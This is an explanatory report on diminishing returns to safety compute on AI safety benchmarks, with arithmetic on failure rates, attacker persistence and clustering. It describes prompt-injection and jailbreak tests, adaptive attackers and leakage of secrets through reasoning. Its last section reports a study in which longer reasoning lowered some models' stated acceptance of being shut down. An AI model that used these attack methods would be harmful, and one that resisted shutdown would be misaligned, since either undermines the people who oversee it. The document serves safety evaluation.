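# Diminishing returns to safety compute near the top of AI safety benchmarks

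## Safety benchmarks and the compute spent on them

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model behaves unsafely. The tester sends the model a fixed set of requests, judges each response, and reports the share that were safe. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish these scores in system cards, the documents released with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Many published scores are now between 95% and 100%.

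"Safety compute" is the computing power a developer spends to make a model safer or to check that it is safe. Raising a benchmark score and checking it both use safety compute. The same chips could train a more capable model or serve more customers, so at a high enough score a developer has to ask how much another fraction of a point improves safety. The answer depends a good deal on what a point represents.

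### How testers produce a safety score

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, groups five public benchmarks into one standard comparison of 24 models. Among them, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 unsafe prompts, HarmBench has 321, and a collection of human-written attacks on an Anthropic model has 38,961. With one response per prompt, a single bad answer lowers the score by one percentage point on SimpleSafetyTests and by about a third of a point on HarmBench.

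Developers also write their own test sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a set modelled on real conversations, many of them long. The company created it because recent models were scoring almost perfectly on an older set. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes sets built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A score therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as the model, so a model with 95% on a hard set may well be safer than one with 99% on an easy set.

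Next, the model responds. The tester must choose between testing the bare model that programmers reach through an interface and testing the model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Anthropic reports scores for both versions of Claude Fable 5.1, and the version in its consumer app scores almost five points higher.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often repeat each prompt. In one test of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic uses 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones and runs each ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs. The repeats measure how reliably the model handles those 122 requests, but they don't test it on new ones.

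Some tests use a whole conversation instead of a single prompt. Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics for an imaginary user, and a second Claude model plays that user, steering the conversation toward something harmful. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

There are usually too many responses for people to grade, so developers leave much of the grading to an autograder, a language model that judges whether another model's answer was safe. OpenAI's graders check each output against the relevant company policy, and OpenAI calls the share of outputs with no violation "not_unsafe".

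Safety benchmark answers are easier to grade when the rule is clear. In one test in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tried to make the model print the word "COMPROMISED", and human judges and the autograder agreed every time. On requests for help with something illicit, such as plagiarising academic work, even the humans often disagreed about whether an answer was general information or usable help.

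The last step is to divide the number of safe responses by the total number of responses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. The rest count working instructions for making a weapon and a slightly too detailed answer about dieting as one failure each.

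### What the percentages measure

Three measures come up constantly.

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives no harmful help. If a user asks what dose of an illegal drug to inject, for example, a response that declines and points to medical help counts as harmless. Anthropic describes a harder case, in which Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name the dose but then gave specifics on how to make an injection safer. The company deliberately grades this test conservatively, and it flagged many responses for procedural detail even when the model was actively discouraging drug use.

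The attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues gave a model a question and a web page containing the answer, but planted instructions in the page telling the model to print "COMPROMISED" rather than answer. They sampled several answers per prompt and counted how often the attack succeeded. Some developers instead report the share of attacks that failed.

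Over-refusal is the refusal of an acceptable request. The 61 legitimate requests in the Claude Code test include running tools that map a computer network. Both security staff and attackers use such tools, and a model that refuses to help the security staff is over-refusing. Testers need to measure over-refusal because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate, even though nobody would use it.

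The failure rate on any of these tests is the share of cases in which the model behaves unsafely, or 100% minus the safety score. A model that scores 99% has a failure rate of 1%.

### Where safety compute goes

Developers spend safety compute in four ways, and the bills arrive at different times.

Developers do safety training before release, once per model, however many people later use the model. One form, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. Another is adversarial training. Ordinary training reduces a model's average error over many examples, while adversarial training tries to reduce its error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Those worst versions have to be searched for, and Zaremba and colleagues say the method takes a lot of compute. They consider it a deeper problem that the developer has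 to know in advance what kinds of changes attackers will try. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to supply attacks for training.

The second use of safety compute is reasoning at answer time. Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and a developer can let that chain run longer. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks in the study. This compute costs money on every request, including the great majority that come from people with no bad intentions.

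Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a thousand extra tokens of reasoning add 4 cents to a request, or $4 million over a hundred million requests. The developer's own cost is presumably lower, and not all of it should be attributed to safety, since longer reasoning also tends to improve answers in other ways.

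Classifiers and monitors are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI describes its protection as layers of refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse after the fact. Building a classifier takes compute once, but running it adds compute to every request it covers. The added amount can be small for a simple classifier and much larger for a system that follows everything an agent does. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

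The fourth use of compute is testing, which makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. The developer tests each version of the model once, then again after any large change. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to see how often it misbehaved. Anthropic tests its models with an automated attacker that can make 400 calls per session and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It runs this evaluation eight times for each model.

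Any claim about returns to safety compute depends on whether the compute is used in training or while the model is running. A training run takes the same compute whether a thousand people or a billion use the model, so the compute per user falls as use grows. Longer reasoning and monitoring take more compute as traffic grows.

Some safety compute also has no effect on standard benchmark scores. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run their standard tests of harmful requests on the model without the classifiers and monitors that protect it in production. A developer could therefore double the compute it uses for monitors, stop many more harmful answers from reaching users, and publish the same score. Some tests do cover the whole protected system (Anthropic's 400-call attacker targets a model with its safeguards on), but they are scored separately. Anyone claiming that more safety compute no longer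 raises scores needs to specify which compute and which test they mean.

### The case for stopping, and the case for going on

The argument for spending less near the top of a benchmark is short:

1. Near the top, more compute buys ever fewer points.
2. Fewer points mean less risk removed.
3. So the money is better spent elsewhere.

Compute spent elsewhere could go toward a more capable model, but it could just as well go toward other safety work, such as looking for dangers that no benchmark covers.

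Returns measured in points must diminish near the top of a benchmark, because a model at 99% can gain at most one more point, however much compute it uses. Finding out how quickly failure rates fall as compute rises requires experiments that vary the compute and count the failures. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 5% gains five points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% gains only half a point, even though both halve the number of failures. A half-point gain is evidence of improvement only if the benchmark can still distinguish between models at that level and the gain is larger than the benchmark's own errors.

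The argument depends mostly on the step from benchmark points to risk. It assumes that a point near the top represents about as much harm as a point lower down, so that small gains in score are small gains in safety. The deciding question is whether a higher score means lower risk at all. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm, which is a problem for anyone on either side of this dispute who infers risk directly from benchmark scores.

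Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on how much the next safety point is worth to a lab, compared with its cost and the best other use of the compute. A small reduction in risk can justify a high cost if the harm is severe enough, while even a large reduction can be a poor use of money that would do more elsewhere.

The opposing argument starts from the number of people who use these systems:

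1. A widely used model faces so many harmful requests and attacks that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures.
2. The failures that remain after safety work are the ones that matter at that scale, because determined attackers go looking for them and may need only one.
3. So the last points are worth the most.

One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra gives an attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the model withstands 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it withstands them about 90% of the time. On an ordinary benchmark, the two models would score only 0.9 percentage points apart. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, so the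 true figures could be higher or lower.

This argument holds only if developers can establish failure rates of one in a thousand, or one in a million, before release, so it depends on how much a test can show when the model passes every case. It also depends on which failures remain. If they are mostly answers like the one about safer injections, which a strict grader marks down but which may do little damage, the last points are worth less than the argument implies. If they are mostly openings that a patient attacker can find and reuse, the last points could be worth more than all the earlier ones together. A pass/fail score is the same in both cases, so settling the matter requires evidence about how severe the remaining failures are and how often people run into them in real use.

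## What counts as a diminishing return: points, ratios and harm

Whether returns to safety compute diminish depends on whether a developer counts benchmark points, the proportion of failures removed, or harm prevented. The same spending can look wasteful by one measure and worthwhile by another.

### A compute curve, with and without a floor

Suppose a model's failure rate is 10% divided by the square root of its safety compute, measured as a multiple of the amount the developer uses now.

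| Compute | Failure rate | Safety score | Points gained | Points per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | | |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 1.25 | 0.026 |

Each quadrupling of safety compute halves the failures, so returns measured as ratios stay constant. Returns measured in points diminish, because each quadrupling gains half as many points as the previous one and takes four times as much additional compute. The gain per unit of compute therefore falls eightfold at every step.

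This return is constant only per multiplication of compute. The first halving takes 3 extra units of compute and the third takes 48, so the marginal return, meaning the gain from one more unit, falls even when the developer counts in ratios. It falls fourfold at each step, compared with eightfold when the developer counts in points.

The curve is a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a power law for a related setting, where a model gets many attempts at each of a set of problems that are assumed to vary in difficulty. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the average failure rate then falls slowly because the hard ones remain. This makes a power law plausible for safety work too, but the square root is arbitrary, and only experiments can determine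 the real slope for a given kind of safety compute.

Now suppose that more compute can't remove some failures, and the failure rate is 1% plus 9% divided by the square root of compute. The rate still starts at 10%, then falls to 5.5%, 3.25% and about 2.1% at 4, 16 and 64 units. The three quadruplings remove 45%, 41% and 35% of the remaining failures. At 10,000 units the rate is 1.09%, and another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it only to 1.009%. If the full 10% fell with the square root of compute, the same increase would cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.01%.

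Points gained shrink on both curves, so shrinking gains in points can't tell a developer which curve a model is on. Ratios can. If each quadrupling removes a smaller share of the failures than the one before, that kind of compute may be running out of failures it can fix. (Some of the remaining "failures" may also be grading mistakes, which no amount of safety training will remove.)

When one safety method stops reducing a model's failures, another may still reduce them. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, the bare version of Claude Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time and the version in the consumer app failed 0.47% of the time, about an eleventh as often. Anthropic attributes the difference to the safety instructions in the app's system prompt, which take very little compute compared with a training run. Even if gains from training had leveled off at 5%, other safety work could still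 have reduced failures further.

### Many separate small harms

Many bad answers do limited damage to one person at a time. For harms of this kind, the expected total is a product:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of real occasions on which the model could fail in that way, and severity is the average damage per failure. With 100 million occasions a year, a gain of one percentage point prevents a million bad answers, whether the score rises from 90% to 91% or from 98% to 99%. Points are therefore the right unit when measuring harm, and the case for stopping is strongest on this measure. On the curve without a floor, the first 3 extra units of compute prevent 5 million bad answers a year, while the last 48 prevent 1.25 million.

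A one-point improvement can still prevent far more potential harm on one model than on another. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios, then combined the failure rates with estimates of how many teenagers use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because Yu and colleagues put OpenAI's platform share at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure rather than counts of injured teenagers, but a modest error in the inputs wouldn't close the gap.

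Exposure also varies by topic. In another of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were also almost three times as common as self-harm requests in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The ratio of about two to one on the benchmark therefore became about six to one in expected failures per query.

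Yu and colleagues also run the multiplication in dollars, for copyright. They start from a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and multiply it by four rough estimates:

- About 1% of queries are relevant attacks.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation.
- A medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year.
- Damages average about $31,600.

The product is roughly $14,000 a year. Halving the failure rate would add 0.3 points to the score and save about $7,000. On a platform with a hundred times the traffic, the same 0.3-point gain would save about $700,000.

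### An attacker who keeps trying

Someone determined to get a harmful answer may keep trying after the first refusal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed for one success is 1/*p*. That is 10 attempts against a model that refuses 90% of the time, 20 at 95%, 100 at 99% and 200 at 99.5%. Raising the refusal rate by five points, from 90% to 95%, adds 10 expected attempts, while raising it by half a point, from 99% to 99.5%, adds 100.

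Ratios suit this kind of harm because halving the failure rate doubles the expected number of attempts an attacker needs, whatever the starting rate. On the curve without a floor, that number goes from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80, so each quadrupling of compute adds more attempts than the last. The return per unit of compute still falls, from 3.3 extra attempts to 1.7 and then 0.8, but it only halves at each step, whereas the return in points fell eightfold.

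Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should report a similar measure, because when a test allows ten tries, a model that complies on the first gets the same attack success rate as one that complies on the tenth.

Extra work protects people only if it makes some attackers fail or give up. Suppose that every attacker makes 50 attempts and then stops. Cutting the failure rate per attempt from 10% to 5% lowers an attacker's chance of success from 99.5% to about 92%, which would deter few attackers. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance from about 40% to 22%, so a half-point improvement near the top of the benchmark stops more attackers than a five-point improvement lower down. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the chance only from about 5% to 2.5%, because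 most attackers were already failing. As the failure rate falls, each halving therefore prevents more harm at first and then less, and the peak depends on how long attackers persist.

The average of 1/*p* attempts can also make a system look safer than it is when there are many attackers. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, but about one in ten succeeds within the first ten. If one of them publishes what worked, the others can use it instead of making 100 attempts of their own.

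### One failure is enough

Some failures could be so bad that the total number hardly matters and the question is whether there is even one. If each failure causes a disaster, the chance of disaster over *N* independent occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a million occasions:

| Failure rate | Safety score | Expected failures | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10,000 | almost 100% |
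| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Going from 99% to 99.99% adds almost a whole point but barely changes the chance of disaster, since the model still fails a hundred times on average. The last step removes most of the risk, though it adds only 0.00009 points. A further tenfold cut in the failure rate would bring the chance of disaster to about 1%, so reductions in risk also diminish once the expected number of failures is well below one.

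This arithmetic is the best available support for the view that the last points are worth the most, but it's a weaker argument for buying more safety compute than it looks. On the curve without a floor, a failure rate of one in a million takes 10 billion units of compute, and one in ten million takes a trillion. Nearly all the compute used to get there would barely reduce this kind of risk, and a developer would need millions of tests without a failure to know that the model had reached such a low rate.

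Reducing exposure takes less compute than reducing the failure rate. For small failure rates, the chance of disaster depends on exposure (*N*) times the failure rate (*p*), so cutting either one tenfold lowers the risk by the same amount. Anthropic does something like this with Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, by limiting direct access to vetted people and organisations.

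The formula also treats every failure as a disaster, which is too pessimistic for most of the dangers people have in mind. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a model still needs the skill and materials to build it. Suppose one failure in 10,000 leads to disaster. Over a million occasions, a failure rate of 1 in 100 gives a 63% chance of disaster, and 1 in 1,000 gives 9.5%. The most valuable improvement is then from 99% to 99.9%, which is well within the range of published scores. If only one failure in a million led to disaster, a model at 99% would carry only about a 1% risk. Benchmarks that grade a model's answers don't measure the fraction of failures that lead to disaster, so people who agree about the scores can reasonably disagree about what the next tenth of a point is worth.

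### When failures cluster on particular prompts

The calculations for the persistent attacker and the single disaster both assume that the model is equally likely to fail on every attempt. Real models fail much more often on some prompts than on others, so an average failure rate can be badly misleading about what an attacker can do.

Suppose two models both score 99%. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the other 98%.

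| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 99% | 99% |
| Share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries | 63% | 2% |
| Average tries for another failure on a prompt that has already worked | 100 | 2 |

Model B is much harder to attack for someone who wants one specific harmful answer. There is a 98% chance that no number of tries will work, whereas calculating 1/*p* from the average failure rate gives an expected wait of about 100 tries. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer would do better against Model B. Collecting ten harmful answers from Model A takes about 1,000 attempts. With Model B, it takes about 100 attempts to find a weak prompt by switching prompts after each refusal, then about 18 more to get nine more harmful answers from that prompt.

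Because there are two types of prompt, the value of a half-point gain also depends on how the developer achieves it. If the developer of Model B repairs half of the weak prompts, the score rises to 99.5% and a patient attacker can succeed on only 1% of prompts. If the developer instead halves the failure rate on every weak prompt, from 50% to 25%, the score also rises to 99.5%. But the attacker can still succeed on all of the weak prompts within a few tries, needing an average of four attempts instead of two.

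*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which deals with models making repeated attempts at problems, gives the chance of at least one success in *k* tries as 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*], where *p* is the chance of success per try on a given problem and E is the average over problems. The same formula applies to attacks. For a given average success rate per try, any variation in *p* between prompts lowers the share of prompts that break under repeated tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports such variation in data on mathematical problems and on attacks against models. The chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially on any single prompt, but its average across prompts shrinks much more slowly because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success on each try.

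Clustering matters less for the chance of at least one disaster. To calculate that chance, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own failure probability, multiply together the chances that each one passes safely, and subtract the result from 1. If a million requests are independent draws from the same traffic, Models A and B carry the same risk, and a developer needs only the average failure probability. Jones and colleagues note that the worst few queries often account for most of the risk. They also found cases in which the total risk was high although no single query was likely to fail.

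A problem arises when the requests are not independent draws. If all one million are copies of one randomly chosen prompt, Model B has about a 2% chance of failing even once, while Model A is almost certain to fail. Real traffic is somewhere between independent draws and copies of a single prompt, since people copy attacks from one another, so a million requests may amount to far fewer independent trials.

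### What attack tests show about clustering

Anthropic's results contain clear signs of clustering. In one test, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, and made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors for hidden instructions switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every scenario had been equally weak, that rate would have broken about 39 of the 40. The attacker broke 18. (A safety classifier passed most of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so this is a result for the whole product more than for the new model.)

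When Claude Opus 5 was tested without the detectors, the attacker succeeded in a slightly higher share of attempts, 2.68%, but broke 27 scenarios. The two results are close when measured by attempts, but the number of scenarios broken is 50% larger in one than in the other.

In a smaller test, where the agent operated a computer through its screen, only 5 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 38,000. In that scenario, one in 40 attempts succeeded on average, and in the other 13 none did. The average across all 14 was one in 560.

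VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one attempt had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% by the 24th.

The formula that assumes independent attempts is more accurate over short runs. On a separate benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 3.6% of the time within ten, close to the formula's prediction of about 3.9%. The gap is wider at fifteen attempts, where the observed rate was 4.8% and the predicted rate about 5.8%. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for a casual attacker who makes a handful of attempts, but it increasingly overstates how many targets an attacker will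 break by trying repeatedly.

The estimate 1/*p* can also overstate the effort an attacker needs, because a good attacker learns. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its coding attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning and detectors on, the success rate per attempt rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 11 to all 40. The expected effort fell from about 256 attempts to between five and six, with no change to the model. Anthropic regards this as a very permissive test, since the attacker trained on the scenarios used to grade it, and real attackers rarely get that chance. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating *p* as a fixed property of a model. Jones and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the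 model.

### Mild and grave failures

Failures also cluster by topic, and a bad answer can do more damage on some topics than on others. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 on Anthropic's test of harmful requests. Most of that gap came from questions about illegal substances, where many of the flagged answers were mild, such as advice on safer injections. The same version of Fable 5.1 failed 0.10% of single harmful requests about child safety, compared with 5.33% on the full test. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5.5 also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances.

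To estimate total harm, a developer has to multiply the number of failures of each kind by the harm each one does, then add up the results. Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmful requests and fails on 100. Ninety-nine of the failures are mild and do one unit of harm each, and one is grave and does 1,000 units. The score is 99% and the total harm is 1,099 units. Removing all the mild failures would raise the score to 99.99% but prevent only 9% of the harm, while removing the grave one would raise the score to only 99.01% but prevent 91% of the harm.

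## How failure rates fall as safety compute rises

The best public measurements of returns to safety compute are of reasoning at answer time, because a tester can lengthen a model's reasoning without training a new model. There are fewer measurements for classifiers and very few for safety training. Most failure rates in these studies are well above 1%, so the studies are better evidence of how returns fall in general than of how they fall in the last percentage point before a perfect score.

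### Longer reasoning with a clear rule

Zaremba and colleagues varied both how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in. In their simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The rule is unambiguous, and anyone can check whether the model followed it.

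Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote the attack and tried again after feedback on each failure, up to 25 times. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more examples or more attempts. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended to zero as the model under attack reasoned for longer. The same happened in most of the tests with instructions planted in a web page.

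Failure rates didn't always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack succeed more often, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they had. They tried to get content that OpenAI's policies restrict, such as extremist material, and collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

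| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked (out of 80) | Average attempts per successful new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 29 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 17 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 15 | 22.6 |

New attacks took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Protection against copied attacks stopped improving much earlier, since the top three levels gave way to almost the same number of prompts. From level 3 upward, more reasoning may have made it harder to find an attack, but it did little against someone who already had one. (With only 20 successes per level, the smaller differences in attempts could easily be chance.)

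### Why more thinking can't repair an unclear rule

For requests to help with real misuse, such as phishing, however, the attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often dropped the stated bad intent and asked about the same subject as general information. The tested model answered, which OpenAI's policy may have allowed, but the autograder compared the answer with the original harmful question and counted a failure. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the flat curve to this mismatch rather than to a lack of robustness.

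Reasoning helps a model apply a rule to a case. More reasoning gives it more chances to detect that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, or that an odd request falls under a ban. But extra reasoning can't answer a question the policy leaves open, such as how much general information about a crime is too much. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear statute correctly, but two careful judges can still reach opposite verdicts under a vague one.

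Suppose a model misapplies its policy on 4% of requests, and on another 2% its interpretation of the policy differs from the grader's. If each increase in reasoning halves the misapplied cases, the measured failure rate falls from 6% to 4%, 3% and 2.5%, but never below 2%. Lowering that limit requires rewriting the policy or fixing the grader, which depends more on staff time than on compute.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included the company's refusal policy, which it reasoned about explicitly. This comparison changed what the model had to reason about but did not vary how long it reasoned.

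*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open-source models. Each model had a reasoning budget. It had to answer at once when it reached the limit, and it got a prompt to continue if it stopped early. As the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Its success at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. By contrast, another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of openly harmful requests at every budget.

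Increasing QwQ-32B's reasoning budget 160-fold cut its failure rate on planted instructions from about 65% to 25%. If the failure rate followed a power law, each quadrupling of reasoning removed about 23% of the remaining failures on that test, and only about 17% on the test with secrets. The illustrative curve without a floor is optimistic by comparison, since each quadrupling removes half.

### When the model has something to work out

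Unclear rules may not be the only reason that reasoning helps so little with openly harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to settle early on whether to refuse or comply, and that later reasoning rarely changes that decision. If that's right, models generate most of the extra tokens after they have decided.

Models have more to reason about when the harm in a request isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which a model can recognize a request's harmful purpose only by combining information scattered through a text.

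| Reasoning effort | Failure rate across context lengths | Failure rate in the shortest context |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.0% | 28% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 9% |
| High | 19.6% | 8% |

Across context lengths, raising effort from low to medium gained 37.6 points, and raising it from medium to high gained 15.8, less than half as much. The share of remaining failures removed fell much less, from 52% to 45%, although the second step more than doubled the length of the reasoning. In the shortest context, the same two steps removed 68% and then 11% of the failures, which looks much more like a failure rate approaching a floor.

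The same increase in reasoning can barely reduce failures on an easy test but greatly reduce them on a hard one. At low effort, most unsafe responses occurred when the model had put the pieces together but hadn't recognised the result as harmful. Extra reasoning gave it a chance to recognise the harm. A developer who measured returns only in the shortest context would have stopped at medium effort, when more reasoning would have removed almost half of the remaining failures in longer contexts.

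### Reasoning may depend on earlier safety training

A clear rule also helps little if an attack prevents the model from making sense of its input. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images with small alterations designed to mislead AI models. More reasoning improved the model's answers, but the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

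McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute at answer time helps more when a model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model must be able to follow instructions about a distorted image before it can use reasoning to resist the distortion. Adversarial training gives it that ability, so models that are already robust should gain the most from further compute.

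The researchers tested this on three similar vision-language models, which accept both images and text, with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker with access to each model's internals altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers added a correct one-sentence description of the object to the prompt and repeated it up to five times. The figures below are for the largest alterations, averaged over 12 tests.

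| Adversarial training | Steps to break the model, no reminder | One reminder | Five reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as RICH predicts. The lightly trained model also gained more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, when the researchers allowed only smaller alterations, closer to those in its training. But two thirds of the heavily trained model's gain came from the first reminder, which gave it a rule it had lacked. The four repetitions, which are the better test of extra compute, added only 12.4 steps.

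In another test, on 200 altered images, the models reasoned in words before answering. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant at their chosen threshold. But the gains were 13, 19 and 22 images, which is weak evidence that the models benefited differently. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

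These are mistakes about images, made mostly by small models, and a leading chatbot's refusals may not behave the same way. If RICH holds more widely, though, a developer can't measure the return on reasoning once and treat it as fixed. A flat curve for reasoning might mean that the model needs more adversarial training, after which the same amount of reasoning would achieve more.

### When longer reasoning makes a model less safe

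More reasoning can also raise the failure rate. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. They suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker who could trigger such loops could waste the defender's compute. It's also possible that difficult cases cause both long reasoning and failure. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview.

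Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning is a larger problem when outsiders can read it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. When they checked the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Scores on openly harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

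The drop on planted instructions matters less than it seems, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change what the model finally says or does. It matters more for secrets and dangerous instructions, since a reader can copy them from the reasoning even if the model refuses in its final answer.

Hiding the reasoning removes most of that danger, but a model that can use tools while it reasons may still do damage before it reaches an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with Phi-4-reasoning, whose resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, only a prompt describing how to call them, so the result is better read as evidence of a risk than as an estimate of its size in commercial agents.

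Longer reasoning can also change a model's stated attitudes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, such as how they felt about developers unplugging them in favour of a better assistant. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1.

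Choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from resisting shutdown, and Claude often questioned whether its apparent preference was real. Most of the other safety tasks in the study showed flat or noisy trends, so one clear decline is weak evidence that reasoning generally makes models less safe. Still, it is a good reason to test a model at every reasoning length customers can select, as Gema and colleagues recommend.

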